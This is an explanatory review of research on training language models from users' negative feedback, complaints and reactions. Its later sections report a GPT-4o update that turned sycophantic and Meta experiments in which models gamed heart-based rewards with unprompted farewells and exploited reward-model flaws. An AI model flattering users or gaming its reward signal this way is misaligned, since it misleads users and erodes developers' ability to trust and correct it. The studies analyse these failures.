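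Deng's search agents fit less easily, because the verdicts on their final answers could be entirely correct while training still penalised correct searches. A verdict therefore has to be reliable for the particular tokens that training penalises, and a bare verdict on a long answer rarely is. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret in which a model learned substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. But a near miss shares most of its text with a right answer, so penalising it also puts more of that shared text at risk.

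It also matters which mistakes get the penalty. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, wanted to use questions on which every attempt fails. GRPO learns nothing from these, since every attempt gets the same reward and so has an advantage of zero. With 16 attempts per question, this happened on about 45% of questions early in training and 35% at the end. They derived a new reward for wrong answers:

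−p / (D − p)

where p is the probability the model gives the answer and D is smaller when a question has more correct answers. If D is 1, a wrong answer with a probability of 0.60 gets −1.5, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets −0.01. The corresponding loss is −ln(1 − p/D), which becomes the unlikelihood loss when D is 1. On mathematics problems, this consistently beat ordinary GRPO with both a Llama and a Qwen model, mostly through gains on the harder problems. The improvement is what one would expect if penalties help mainly when they hit likely mistakes.

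The condition that verdicts be reliable is largely untested for human feedback. The mathematics experiments used automatic checkers, and none of these studies measured how penalties perform as the share of wrong verdicts rises. Random errors wouldn't necessarily reverse the training. With the flag rates from the earlier example, penalties on fresh responses would still favour the good ones on average, but the training signal would be about 53 times weaker than with a perfect checker, and much noisier. Systematic errors are worse, because if users flag blunt but correct answers more often than invented citations, penalties will shift the model towards the invented citations.

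Negative feedback can also go out of date. A thumbs-down from last year applies to an answer from last year's model, and the current model may already be very unlikely to give it. Penalising that answer then risks the squeezing effect.

### Are prohibitions better signals than preferences?

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (March 2026), Cheng argues that negative feedback is better in principle, not just useful under the right conditions. Which of two answers is better depends on the reader, the purpose and many qualities that affect one another, so no finite set of comparisons can capture it. But an error is often a separate fact that someone can check, such as whether an answer reveals private data. Each new prohibition rules out more answers and never readmits any, so after enough prohibitions, the remaining answers should be roughly acceptable. Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's view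 of science, in which one counterexample can refute a general claim but no number of confirmations can prove it.

Cheng also uses the argument to explain why models flatter their users. People comparing two answers tend to favour the one that agrees with them, so a model trained on comparisons learns to agree. Asking "What is wrong with this answer?" should reduce that bias. This is a plausible and testable reason to change what annotators are asked, but the paper offers no experiments of its own.

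The evidence Cheng cites from other work is weaker than it looks. In Zhu's experiment, the most striking example, the same checker produced the verdicts "right" and "wrong", and both were equally easy to verify. The advantage of penalties there comes from how the two kinds of update change the model's probabilities, not from prohibitions being clearer than preferences. KTO, which Cheng also cites, trains on good examples as well as bad ones.

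Adding a rule to a list of prohibitions never permits something the list already banned, but penalising one output of a neural network can undo an earlier penalty on another. Penalising "boiling" made "hot" more likely, and would have done so even if an earlier penalty had made "hot" less likely. The Pong agents that forgot their penalties had a similar problem. A thumbs-down also doesn't specify which prohibition the answer broke, so somebody still has to work that out.

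People's objections also aren't always as stable as the argument requires, as the complaint about the pasta recipe showed. Even a perfect list of prohibitions wouldn't make a model useful, because a model could satisfy all of them by refusing every request. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples, and proposes prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and consistency.

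For those purposes, a clear prohibition has a practical advantage because annotators can probably apply it more consistently than they can rank two answers. But the developer can enforce it with a classifier instead of turning it into a negative gradient.

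## Do the words of a complaint help more than the bare verdict?

A thumbs-down on a long answer penalises the sound steps along with the faulty one. A complaint in words can point to the fault, and chat logs already contain many such complaints, so developers would like to train on them. Researchers often sort them into four kinds, following a scheme that Don-Yehiya and colleagues developed in earlier work:

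| Kind of complaint | Example | What it adds to "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "I meant a wool jumper" | A clearer question |
| Pointing out an error | "That's not right" | Nothing, or the location of the fault |
| Correcting the error | "Wool needs 30 degrees, not 60" | All or part of the right answer |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure about 60 degrees?" | Often the location of a doubt |

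Clarification is loosely defined. It can mean that the user doubts the answer, as here, or wants information the answer left out.

### Finding complaints in chat logs

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They took 75 from LMSYS, whose users were mostly there to compare models, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. They found feedback in more than half of the labelled messages, and in 85 of the 86 WildChat messages from the fifth onwards. Nearly all of the feedback was negative.

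These rates are high partly because the definition of negative feedback is broad. For example, when a user called an answer good and asked the assistant to continue from step 17, the request to continue counted as negative feedback. Refusals don't explain the complaints, since they made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

Requests that led to praise scored slightly higher for toxicity than random requests. When Liu and colleagues read them, they found that users tended to praise the assistant for complying with improper requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward some of this compliance too, which is one reason Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints.

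Nobody can label millions of conversations by hand, so a language model has to find the complaints. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations and some worked examples. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained any. When it also had to tell complaints from praise, it found 58% of the complaints, but only 30% of the messages it labelled as complaints really were. The task is somewhat ambiguous for people too. Two of the researchers labelled the same 54 or so conversations, and their agreement, measured by *Cohen's kappa*, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which kind. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

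### Training on rewritten answers

Liu's team then tested whether using the content of complaints produces better training data. GPT-4o-mini wrote two replacements for each answer that had drawn a complaint, one using only the user's request and the other also using the old answer and the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate one set of replacements or the other, using 20,000 conversations each time. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are more complex and about five times as long.

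| Source of complaints and model trained | MT-Bench, complaint unseen | MT-Bench, complaint seen | WildBench, complaint unseen | WildBench, complaint seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three out of four cases on the short questions, but it hurt every time on the harder ones, once by 20 points.

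The researchers suggest that a complaint often reveals a wish the user hadn't stated. When the user wanted the pasta recipe to be vegan, the replacement is vegan, but training pairs it with the original request, which didn't mention veganism, so the model learns to guess at unstated wishes. That may help with a short, vague question, but WildBench questions state in detail what the user wants, and a model that adds its own guesses will follow them less closely. The detector's errors could do similar damage. If most of the "complaints" in the training data were new requests, as the 30% figure suggests, GPT-4o-mini was often rewriting an answer to suit a different question.

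The researchers also used KTO to train on bare verdicts. Imitating the complaint-informed replacements beat KTO in seven of eight comparisons, and imitating the replacements written without the complaint beat it in all eight. Most of the advantage therefore came from having a stronger model write new answers, and little of it from what users had said.

Knowing which answers had drawn complaints didn't help reliably either. When GPT-4o-mini worked from the request alone, rewriting answers that users had complained about gave better MT-Bench results than rewriting random ones in only two of four cases. On WildBench, rewriting random answers gave slightly better results in three cases and clearly better results in the fourth.

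### Do graders overlook the fixes?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that complaints are useful and that the usual way of grading hides it. To test this, they needed faults whose correct fix they knew. They took 500 hard questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, with answers from a strong model, and had another model plant an error in each answer in four different ways:

- swapping a cause and its effect
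- deleting an essential detail
- replacing a name or number with a wrong one
- reversing a logical condition.

This gave them 2,000 faulty answers, each with a simulated complaint. They also collected 1,000 real complaints. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised each answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. The table shows how often the revision dealt with the problem.

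| | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

(The paper also gives 49.2% and 80.8% for the small model on planted errors. The gain is over 30 points either way.)

These complaints included the fix. A bare "wrong" brought only about a third as much improvement, and it didn't help with every type of error. On swapped causes and effects, the large model fixed 84.8% of errors unaided and 79.6% after being told only that it was wrong, though a difference this small may be chance.

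The researchers then had an *LLM judge*, a language model used to compare answers, choose between the two revisions without seeing the complaint. On real complaints, the judge preferred the uninformed revision of the large model in 55% of cases and the informed one in 33%, and called the rest ties. Some of these choices may be fair, because both revisions may have solved the problem and the uninformed one may read better. So the researchers looked only at pairs in which the informed revision had dealt with the problem and the other hadn't. The judge chose the fixed answer this often:

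| | Large model's revisions | Small model's revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 54.6% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints | 34% | 54% |

The judge could detect planted errors when the error was the only difference between two answers. It preferred the original to the faulty version at least 96% of the time. Two revisions, however, differ in many ways. Revisions made without the complaint changed style more often and content less often, and the judge seemed to prefer the more polished writing.

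Judges are also more likely to miss errors they couldn't have fixed themselves. The researchers had the large model judge pairs of the small model's revisions, where only one revision in each pair had fixed the error. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the same error unaided, but in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the complaint. This makes learning from users harder, because a complaint is most valuable when it reports something the model doesn't know, and a similar model is then less reliable at judging whether the complaint helped.

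### How far the reply settles the dispute

The results on planted errors are strong evidence that models can use an accurate complaint. The errors were real and the right fix was known. When people checked a sample of the judgments about whether a revision had fixed the error, they largely agreed with them (kappa 0.81).

The results on real complaints are much weaker. In those tests, a revision succeeded if it addressed the complaint. A model that has read the complaint will do that more often than one that has to guess it, even if the complaint is mistaken. If a user wrongly insists that wool should be washed at 90 degrees, a revision that says so counts as a success. The verdicts are also doubtful, because human agreement with them was only 0.24 on 63 real cases.

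The same doubt applies to the finding about judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro first judged whether each revision had addressed the complaint, and then, without seeing the complaint, which revision was better. The pairs were chosen because it had judged one revision a success and the other a failure, so mistakes in that first judgment are more common among these pairs. In some of the real cases where the judge "preferred the unfixed answer", its preference may therefore have been right.

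The real complaints were also a favourable selection, because the researchers used only the 47.9% that a model had judged to apply to everyone. Liu's team had trained on complaints of every sort, including personal ones. The reply also involved no training and tested only revision of the answer that drew the complaint. Making a recipe vegan helps the person who asked for that, but the model shouldn't learn from it to make recipes vegan for everyone.

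Grading errors could still explain part of the original result. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, and if it misses fixes mainly on problems that are hard for it, it would undervalue complaint-trained models more on WildBench than on MT-Bench. But the same pattern would appear if the models learned personal wishes as general rules. Only human grading of the trained models, or questions with checkable answers, could separate the two explanations.

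### Separating personal complaints from general ones

If personal wishes are the problem, sorting complaints before training should help. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into parts and sorted them by comparing each part with the original request. In the jumper example, "60 degrees will ruin wool" is a fix that every good answer needs. "Keep it to three steps" is an optional refinement, since a longer answer could also be good. "Now write me a poem" contains no feedback on the answer. When a language model sorted the parts of real users' messages this way, it classed 19.4% as necessary fixes, 42.9% as optional refinements and 37.7% as containing no feedback on the answer.

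The method trains two small add-ons to the same model. One learns the necessary fixes as default behaviour. The other checks each finished answer and either leaves it alone or suggests a refinement. With a 14-billion-parameter model trained on real feedback, this raised scores by 3.8 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and by 2.5 on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality. When Li and colleagues taught both the fixes and the refinements as default behaviour, more than half of each gain disappeared. This supports the idea that treating one user's wishes as everybody's does harm, although AlpacaEval also relies on an LLM judge.

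They also found that simulated complaints are much easier to learn from than real ones. Another model checked whether each user's first reaction was relevant, supported by the answer, specific and actionable. Simulated users' reactions met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users.

### Letting the complaint pick out the words

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the complaint to work out which parts of the answer to penalise. The model reads its old answer twice, once with only the conversation up to that point and once with the user's next message added. Each token gets the score

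ln P(token, given the conversation and the user's next message) − ln P(token, given the conversation)

Suppose the model gave "60" a probability of 0.5 when it wrote the washing instructions, and gives it 0.05 after reading "wool can't take that heat". The score is ln(0.05 / 0.5), or −2.3, so training makes "60" less likely. The advice about cornflour is about as probable as before, so it scores about zero. An unrelated next message barely changes any of the probabilities, so the model learns little from it. The method therefore works without a separate complaint detector, provided the model can interpret complaints.

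Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, for example from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about one on hard mathematics and coding questions. When the larger model was trained on a random sample of conversations instead, its gains were smaller and its score on those hard questions fell slightly. These results show that real follow-up messages can improve a model. But they compare each model with itself before training, so they don't show how much bare verdicts on the same answers would have helped. The researchers also warn that users may encourage answers that break safety rules, and the method can't distinguish such encouragement from honest feedback.

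### Learning from bad answers without a penalty

That method still lowers the probability of some tokens, so it carries the risks of any negative gradient. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, avoid penalties by putting the feedback in front of the question and training the model, in the ordinary way, to produce the answer that received it. A bad answer becomes a correct example of what to write when the feedback is "incoherent and incomplete". When the model is in use, the developer puts praise in front of the question, and the model writes the kind of answer that earns it.

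In the ideal case, the trained model follows Bayes' rule:

P(answer, given question and feedback) ∝ P(answer, given question) × P(feedback, given question and answer)

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. For the water temperature in the jumper example, suppose users say "that worked" after half of the answers that recommend cool or cold water, 5% of those that recommend hot and none that recommend boiling:

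| Word | Usual probability | Chance of "that worked" | Probability when "that worked" comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.60 | 5% | 0.13 |
| cool | 0.30 | 50% | 0.67 |
| cold | 0.09 | 50% | 0.20 |
| boiling | 0.01 | 0% | 0 |

The probability taken from "hot" goes to the words that earn praise, whereas after a penalty it goes to whatever was already likely.

Luo and colleagues tested this on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on a fixed set of answers raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 28.8%, less than the 30.4% from imitating correct answers only. Accuracy rose to 38.7% when they added rounds in which the model wrote new answers with praise in front and trained on the feedback those answers received. The first-stage model had already learned what the feedback meant, since on one test it solved 68.5% of problems with praise in front and 17.1% with harsh criticism.

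The same experiment provides one of the fairer comparisons between words and a plain rating. The reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO reached 38.4% using numerical scores from the model that had written the comments, so detailed comments did about as well as a single number per answer. On general reasoning questions the comments had a larger lead, at 47.8% to 43.9%, but GRPO reached 47.5% when the model being trained had first imitated correct answers.

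GPT-5-nano, rather than a person, wrote all of this feedback, usually in the style of a professional reviewer. When it imitated the vaguer comments of ordinary users, accuracy in a smaller training setup fell from 35.3% to 32.8%. Praise for brevity also made training unstable, because the model being trained wrote shorter answers, received more praise for being concise and shortened them again. The instability ended when the researchers removed comments about length.

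### Asking users for more than a thumb

Companies can also try to get better complaints. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback. eBay funded the project and employed two of the paper's authors. Those 32 products nearly always invited negative feedback but asked for praise less often or in less detail. Some feedback forms offered reasons that users would struggle to interpret, such as "being lazy" or "overactive refusal".

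After 24 eBay staff assessed some of these forms, the team designed a prototype that asks for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, it offers eight ready-made reasons and a text box, both optional. Ready-made reasons could be a useful compromise between a bare verdict and free text. In the earlier experiments on internet-searching chatbots, feedback about which component had failed helped more than either a bare verdict or free text.

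Even a simple feedback form can be ambiguous. Thirteen eBay users tried the prototype in interviews and disagreed about whether a thumbs-down applied to the latest output or the whole feature. Most didn't realise, or weren't sure, that they could choose several reasons. When the imagined problem was serious, such as harmful content, some ignored the thumbs, which they took for a simple vote, and looked for a way to report it. Developers who train only on thumbs could therefore miss some of the worst faults.

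Frik and colleagues advise against making the details compulsory, because users who don't want to explain may leave without voting. They also recommend a separate "Report a problem" route for serious cases. The study collected opinions on a clickable mock-up of the form, using imaginary problems, so it can't show how many people with a real problem would add details to their vote. eBay plans to use a version of the form for its AI features.

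## What happens when users' reactions become a training reward?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in its ChatGPT assistant. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for models' tendency to please users even when this makes their advice worse. Within three days OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

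OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what changed in the April update. The company trains its models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't report testing the thumbs reward alone, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy it caused.

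The checks before launch also relied on users' reactions. In an *A/B test*, a company gives a new version to some randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The users who tried the new GPT-4o seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests looked good too, but none of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users had responded well. A model trained to please users will tend to do well on a test of whether users are pleased, so the A/B test was a poor way to catch this mistake. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

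### When a correct answer gets a thumbs-down

Suppose users tell an assistant that they always wash wool at 60 degrees and ask it to confirm that this is fine. The correct answer is no. Of the users who react, say 40% give the correct answer a thumbs-up, while 80% give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. The log of these reactions doesn't record which answer was true, so a reward model trained on it will score the correct answer 0.4 and the agreeable one 0.8. Reinforcement learning then makes agreement more likely. This can happen even if users don't want flattery, because they may believe that the correct answer is wrong. More data wouldn't help, because their mistakes all favor agreement.

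A second reward can counteract this. Let w be the weight on a primary reward that gives the correct answer 1 and the agreeable answer 0, and let the thumbs reward have the remaining weight, 1 − w. Agreement then wins only if

0.8 × (1 − w) > w + 0.4 × (1 − w)

which means that w must be below 0.29. But flattery is often harder to detect than a factual error, because an assistant can praise a bad business plan without saying anything false. If the primary reward scores the frank answer only 0.1 higher than the flattering one, flattery wins whenever w is below 0.8. In that case, giving the thumbs slightly more than a fifth of the total weight is enough. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest new reward could take over wherever the old one barely distinguishes between answers.

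There is now some direct evidence that people rate an assistant lower for holding its position. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement and to respectfully hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They gave another no special instructions and told the other two to be mildly or strongly agreeable. They first tested how often each version still gave the right answer after repeated pressure to accept a wrong one. Then 200 people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated that version on five-point scales.

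| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect rating, compared with the accurate version | Satisfaction rating, compared with the accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the accurate version about half a point less than the ordinary one. They lost confidence in their own opinion more often after talking to the accurate version (in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6%), although this difference is less certain.

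The participants never saw the accuracy test, and the policy questions have no agreed answer, so they weren't knowingly preferring wrong answers. The accurate version may also have sounded colder, and the study can't separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its disagreement. Neither agreeable version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, but the extra flattery didn't hurt their ratings either. A reward based on these ratings would give developers no reason to prefer the ordinary model to one that ended up wrong on 91% of questions under pressure.

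People may also give low ratings to help that works. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people to write two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half used a version that made them plan before it wrote a draft. It asked about the brief's reader, purpose and scope, then offered choices about structure and points to consider. The others used the same assistant without the planning step, and everyone used that version for the second brief.

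An LLM judge, which didn't see the formatting, scored the planners' first briefs 0.09 points higher than the other participants' on a scale from 1 to 4. Human raters, who saw the formatting, scored a sample of 107 briefs and found a larger advantage of 0.44 points. Yet the planners rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. The judge also scored the planners' second briefs 0.07 points higher. Three days later, 65% of the planners could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, though only about half of the participants answered the follow-up survey.

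The low ratings were partly fair. The planners spent 28 minutes on the first brief instead of 16 and found the work more demanding, and the improvement was modest. Some would reasonably choose the quicker tool. But the planners couldn't compare their briefs with the ones they would have written otherwise, so their ratings could reflect the extra effort much more easily than the extra quality. Kewenig and colleagues didn't train anything on these ratings, but a company that did would be training its assistant to stop asking such questions.

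### Training a model to earn hearts

Meta has published much more detail than OpenAI about the effects of training on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used conversations with the Meta AI assistant, where users can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction.

The researchers chose hearts after comparing how three reactions related to *retention*, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart went with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. Hearts were therefore only slightly more strongly related to retention than thumbs-down, because lowering the odds by 7% is about as large a change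 as raising them by 7.5%. The researchers also wanted a reaction that was common enough and easy to interpret, and they noticed that hearts tended to go to encouraging messages. None of this shows that hearts measure quality, since people who already like the assistant may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. The team labelled those messages 1 and all the others 0, then built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. This resampling inflates the predicted probabilities, but it needn't change which of two answers scores higher. The zeros are a bigger problem, because the lack of a heart is little evidence that a message was bad. A reward model trained on these labels learns what kind of message attracts a heart, which isn't the same as what makes an answer good. Hearts were most common in emotional conversations,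 recommendations and personal writing, and the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

It also gave low scores to some correct refusals, since people rarely send a heart when the assistant refuses a request. The team tried using a small safety classifier to remove these cases from the training data, but this helped only slightly. They left the data unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward to protect correct refusals.

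The reward model was very good at predicting which versions of the assistant would earn more hearts. The researchers took ten versions that they had not trained to earn hearts, scored each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the average scores with the change in hearts when users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99, but even 0.8 would make the score useful for spotting an update that users will like less. Han and colleagues recommend using the score alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it mainly measures a positive tone.

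They then used the score as a reward. All three versions in their experiment trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and two also had a reward for predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million answers | 1,000 | about 1,100 | 1,280 |
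| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received 28% more hearts, or 280 more per million answers. The moderate version received 9.7% more, but this estimate is much less certain, and the true gain could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Both versions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The biggest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Safety scores fell slightly for both versions.

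The farewells arose because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The ending probably led to both the farewell and the heart, but training rewarded the farewell itself, and the model began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, the aggressive version wished them well and said "bye" again and again. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

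So the reward model could predict hearts accurately and still be a bad guide to helpfulness. Versions it scored higher did earn more hearts from real users. But the ten versions used to calculate the 0.95 correlation had not been trained on its scores, so the correlation couldn't show which habits a model would develop once it was. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. Training would then reward a farewell at the natural end of a conversation but not in the middle of one.

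### Using reactions to rank answers

Another team at Meta decided not to use predicted reactions as a direct reward. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe fifteen versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of answers. They also trained separate models to predict five user signals: carrying on the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a written comment. They concluded that these predictors were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

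| Bias | What users do | What a predictor learns to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Ignore a useful clarifying question, then reward the final answer | Long answers over clarifying questions |
| End-of-chat reactions | Press thumbs-up while saying goodbye | Thanks, farewells and flattery |
| Uneven ratios | React more positively in some uses than in others | Certain kinds of conversation |
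| Earlier mood | React to how the whole conversation has gone | Answers that follow a happy exchange |

Some kinds of conversation get a higher share of positive reactions than others, which can make a useless predictor look good. Suppose 90 of 100 reactions to romantic role-play are positive, but only 50 of 100 reactions to generated images are. A predictor that scores all role-play above all images, regardless of quality, will rank a random liked message above a random disliked one about 74% of the time (counting ties as half). Yet it can't tell a good image from a bad one. If a developer used it as a reward, a model might raise its score most easily by steering conversations towards romance.

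Nie and colleagues therefore used the predictors only to help rank answers. As in the earlier experiments on internet-searching chatbots, the chat model learned to imitate the highest-ranked of several candidate answers. They added two scores to this ranking, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation. They did not use the other three predictors, including the one for thumbs-down.

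Ranking limits how far a flawed score can push the model in one round. If 1% of a model's answers contain an unnecessary farewell and it writes four candidates per prompt, about 4% of prompts will have a candidate with a farewell. Even if the score always favours farewells, one round of selection can make them at most four times as common. This limit doesn't hold over many rounds. Han's team also chose the best of four answers, but they updated the model over roughly 10,000 steps, and it still learned to say "bye". So whatever protection the CharacterFlywheel approach has probably comes more from the small role it gives users' reactions than from ranking.

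The team had become more cautious after its twelfth version. Before each launch, a reward model compared the new version's answers with the old one's. It usually preferred the new answers 50% to 65% of the time, but for version 12 it preferred them 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users and 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. With real users, version 12 had almost no effect on how many people engaged, and those who did engage did so 2.9% less. The previous version had raised that second measure by 18.2%. The team concluded that version 12 had exploited flaws in the reward model, and it now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning. The reward models behind these figures were trained on annotators' comparisons, so a model can over-optimise other kinds of feedback besides users' reactions.

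Cleaning up the reward doesn't always prevent unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't favour them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on one measure and 19.4% on the other. That is good evidence that the method achieves Meta's goal, but it doesn't show that the conversations were better for the people having them, since a flattering model could also keep people talking.

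### Dislike buttons in recommender systems

When a company trains a chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, one person's reaction helps change the answers that everyone gets. Video platforms let people use similar buttons to adjust their own recommendations. A dislike that reflects one person's taste is useful for this purpose, but users have often complained that pressing the button does nothing.

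Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, a 2022 study of YouTube with 22,722 volunteers, largely supported that complaint. The researchers measured how often YouTube went on recommending videos like the ones a volunteer had rejected, and how much of this each control prevented:

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
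| Don't recommend channel | 43% |

The most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", was also the most specific. It identifies what the person wants to avoid, whereas a dislike might apply to the topic, the presenter or just that one video. But even this control let through more than half of the unwanted recommendations.

A more recent test of TikTok found a much stronger effect. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts on simulated phones. They had an account watch cooking videos until these made up a large part of its feed, then copied its viewing history to new accounts so that several accounts started from the same point. Over the next 200 videos per account, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not interested". The last figure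 was about the same as for accounts with no history of watching cooking videos.

The accounts that pressed the button had first watched each cooking video, which TikTok normally treats as a sign of interest, so pressing the button evidently outweighed watching. In fifteen further runs with cooking, fitness and sports betting, pressing the button worked better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five.

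This doesn't show that such buttons have improved since 2022, because TikTok and YouTube are different systems and the two studies measured different things. The automated accounts were also unusually persistent, pressing the button on every video that a language model identified as on the topic. A real user would first have to find the button, either in the "Share" menu or by pressing and holding on the video.

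When Kaplan and colleagues had some accounts stop rejecting the topic and start watching it again, the effect often faded. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, the topic returned in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five sports betting runs. It returned less often for accounts that had used the button. The platform's response is reasonable for cooking, since someone who starts watching recipes again may well want more of them. But a few minutes of watching may be a lapse for someone trying to give up gambling, rather than a change of mind, and no one can tell which from viewing data alone.
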